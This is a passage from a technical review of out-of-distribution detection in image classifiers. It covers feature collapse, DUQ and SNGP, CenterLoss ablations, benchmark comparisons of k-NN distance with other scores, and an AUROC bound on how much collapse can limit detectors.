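Two methods from 2020 are designed to prevent collapse during training. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues introduced DUQ in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. It replaces the softmax with a measure of closeness to a learned centre for each class, and penalises the network if its output changes too much or too little when the input changes. DUQ predicts the class with the closest centre, so the smallest distance over all classes is also the distance to the predicted class.

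SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows away from the training features. The limit on stretching works because of the network's residual blocks, which add a learned correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If the correction never changes by more than a fraction $a < 1$ of the change in the input, then

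$$(1-a)\,\|x - x'\| \;\leq\; \|(x + g(x)) - (x' + g(x'))\| \;\leq\; (1+a)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Two different inputs therefore cannot have identical features, though the guarantee weakens with depth. With $a = 0.5$ and eight blocks, inputs 100 apart may be as little as 0.39 apart in the features, while inputs 1 apart may be as much as 25.6 apart. An unfamiliar input can therefore still end up closer to the training data than a familiar one. The bound also depends on distances between raw inputs, which are a poor measure of resemblance for photographs.

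### Does tightening the classes help?

Feature collapse is easy to confuse with neural collapse, in which the training features of each class gather tightly around their mean. Neural collapse need not cause feature collapse. When a class tightens around its mean, unfamiliar inputs become easier to detect if their features stay where they are, but harder to detect if training pulls those features towards the mean too.

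Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports that pulling each class's features closer together worsened OOD detection. CenterLoss does this by penalising the distance between each example's features and the centre of its class during training. With CenterLoss, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but its average AUROC for OOD detection fell from 94.8% to 93.7%.

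This is weak evidence. The comparison rests on one training run of each kind, and repeated runs with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.85 percentage points, not much less than the gap of 1.2. A small network also computed the score from a Mahalanobis distance, a cosine similarity and the entropy of the softmax, rather than from distance alone. That network was trained on house numbers and noise, which were also two of the three kinds of OOD image in the test.

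Other results suggest the opposite. Contrastive training also draws each class together, and it raised the average for k-NN distance on ImageNet from 84.4% to 90.9%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite work by Harun and colleagues in which stronger neural collapse improved OOD detection but made networks less accurate on shifted data. In their own experiments, scores that compare an input with typical class features or with class boundaries did better in networks with stronger collapse.

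These findings can all be true, because CenterLoss only pulls examples towards their own class, while contrastive training also pushes the classes apart. Ray suggests that CenterLoss reduces the margins between classes and distorts the covariance that Mahalanobis distance relies on. The ablation did not test nearest-neighbour distance, and neither effect would necessarily harm it.

### Where nearest-neighbour distance stands now

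Stoica and colleagues ran existing detectors on networks from the OpenOOD benchmark. In the table, fDBD estimates how far an input's features are from the boundaries between classes. SSB-hard contains images that closely resemble ImageNet's.

| Test | Softmax confidence | Energy | k-NN distance | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average | 90.7% | 91.0% | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100, average | 79.3% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
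| ImageNet-200, average | 87.0% | 88.1% | 89.1% | 90.2% |
| ImageNet-200, Textures only | 88.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard only | 80.3% | 79.7% | 76.9% | 80.5% |

*AUROC, averaged over three networks. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.*

The k-NN distance remains competitive on average. As in 2022, it performs best on textures, and it performs worse than softmax confidence on the near-OOD set.

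*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the near-OOD problem to extreme values in the stored features. Suppose most training images have values between 0 and 2 for some feature, but one has a value of 6. An ordinary input with a value of 1 differs from that image by 5, while an unfamiliar input with a value of 5 differs by only 1. The extreme value makes the unfamiliar input look better supported.

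Their remedy clips each stored value to the usual range for that feature and leaves the new input unchanged. In the example, the 6 becomes a 2, and the differences become 1 and 3. On iNaturalist, clipping lowered the share of OOD images that k-NN distance accepted by 5.65%. (Liu and colleagues count iNaturalist as near-OOD, but Müller and Hein count it as far-OOD, so results for "near-OOD" are not always comparable.) Clipping uses no labels, so it would work equally well on the stored features of a single class.

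On ImageNet, the best recent scores start from the logits. In *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), the energy score computed after clipping unusually high activations had an average AUROC of 93.3% on a ResNet-50. Multiplying that score by the average strength of the network's activations raised the AUROC to 96.2%. Sun and colleagues' best result on the same type of network was 93.8%, for k-NN distance with contrastive training and clipped activations. Hassan and colleagues report that their multiplier also improves k-NN distance. Their gains were marginal for telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart, and they attribute this to the similarity of the learned features.

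Detector rankings also depend on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores across four training sets and several training methods. They included NNGuide, which combines similarity to training examples with the classifier's confidence, but not plain k-NN distance. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to group OOD sets into near, mid and far by how much their images and class names differ from those of the training set.

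| Task | Best scores, convolutional networks | Best scores, fine-tuned ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near-OOD | Energy, largest logit, often NNGuide | No consistent winner |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Distance from the main subspace and related scores |

Distance-based scores thus became more competitive on convolutional networks as the OOD images became less like the training data, much as k-NN distance does better on textures than on SSB-hard. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also used the geometry of a network's training features alone to predict which scores would suit it. This worked between two families of convolutional network, but on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned ViTs the predictions were about as good as a random shortlist of the same length.

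### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues argue that no score based on an ordinary classifier measures whether an input comes from the training distribution. Confidence measures whether the classifier is unsure of the label, and feature distance measures whether the features are unusual. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane if the picture contains features that distinguish the two animals. They conclude that some errors are irreducible, and that larger models, more data or combining both kinds of score will not remove the cause.

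If feature collapse gives two inputs identical last-layer features, the network assigns them the same logits and the same label. Any score computed from those features, the predicted label and the labelled training features is then also the same for both inputs. Adding class labels to the score cannot distinguish them, because the predicted label is computed from the same features.

We can work out how much damage this could do. Suppose that a share $q$ of the OOD inputs have features distributed exactly like those of ordinary inputs. Any score ranks that share no better than chance and the rest perfectly at best, so

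$$\text{AUROC} \leq (1-q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

If a fifth of the OOD inputs have collapsed in this way, no detector based on the features can exceed an AUROC of 90%. A measured AUROC therefore also limits how large $q$ can be. Sun and colleagues' 97.4% on textures means that at most about 5% of those images could have been indistinguishable from ordinary ones. On SSB-hard, the highest AUROC among the methods that Stoica and colleagues compared was 80.6%, so the share could be up to 39%. The true shares may be much smaller. Collapse therefore matters little in practice for textures, but could explain a large part of the errors on near-OOD images.

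Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results support the claim that finding misclassified images and finding OOD images are different tasks, since softmax-based scores were best at the first but seldom best at the second. This is a problem only for someone who uses one score for both. The predicted-class distance measures how well the training data support a label, which is sensible for ordinary inputs even if it misses something about unfamiliar ones.

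The errors are irreducible for a given set of features, but not for the task. In Ren and colleagues' tests, Mahalanobis distance to a class separated CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 much better in a ViT first trained on other images (94.4%) than in a network trained from scratch (74.9%). By the same formula, at most about 11% of the OOD photographs were indistinguishable in the ViT's features. The broader training presumably led the network to keep differences that the 100 classes alone did not require.
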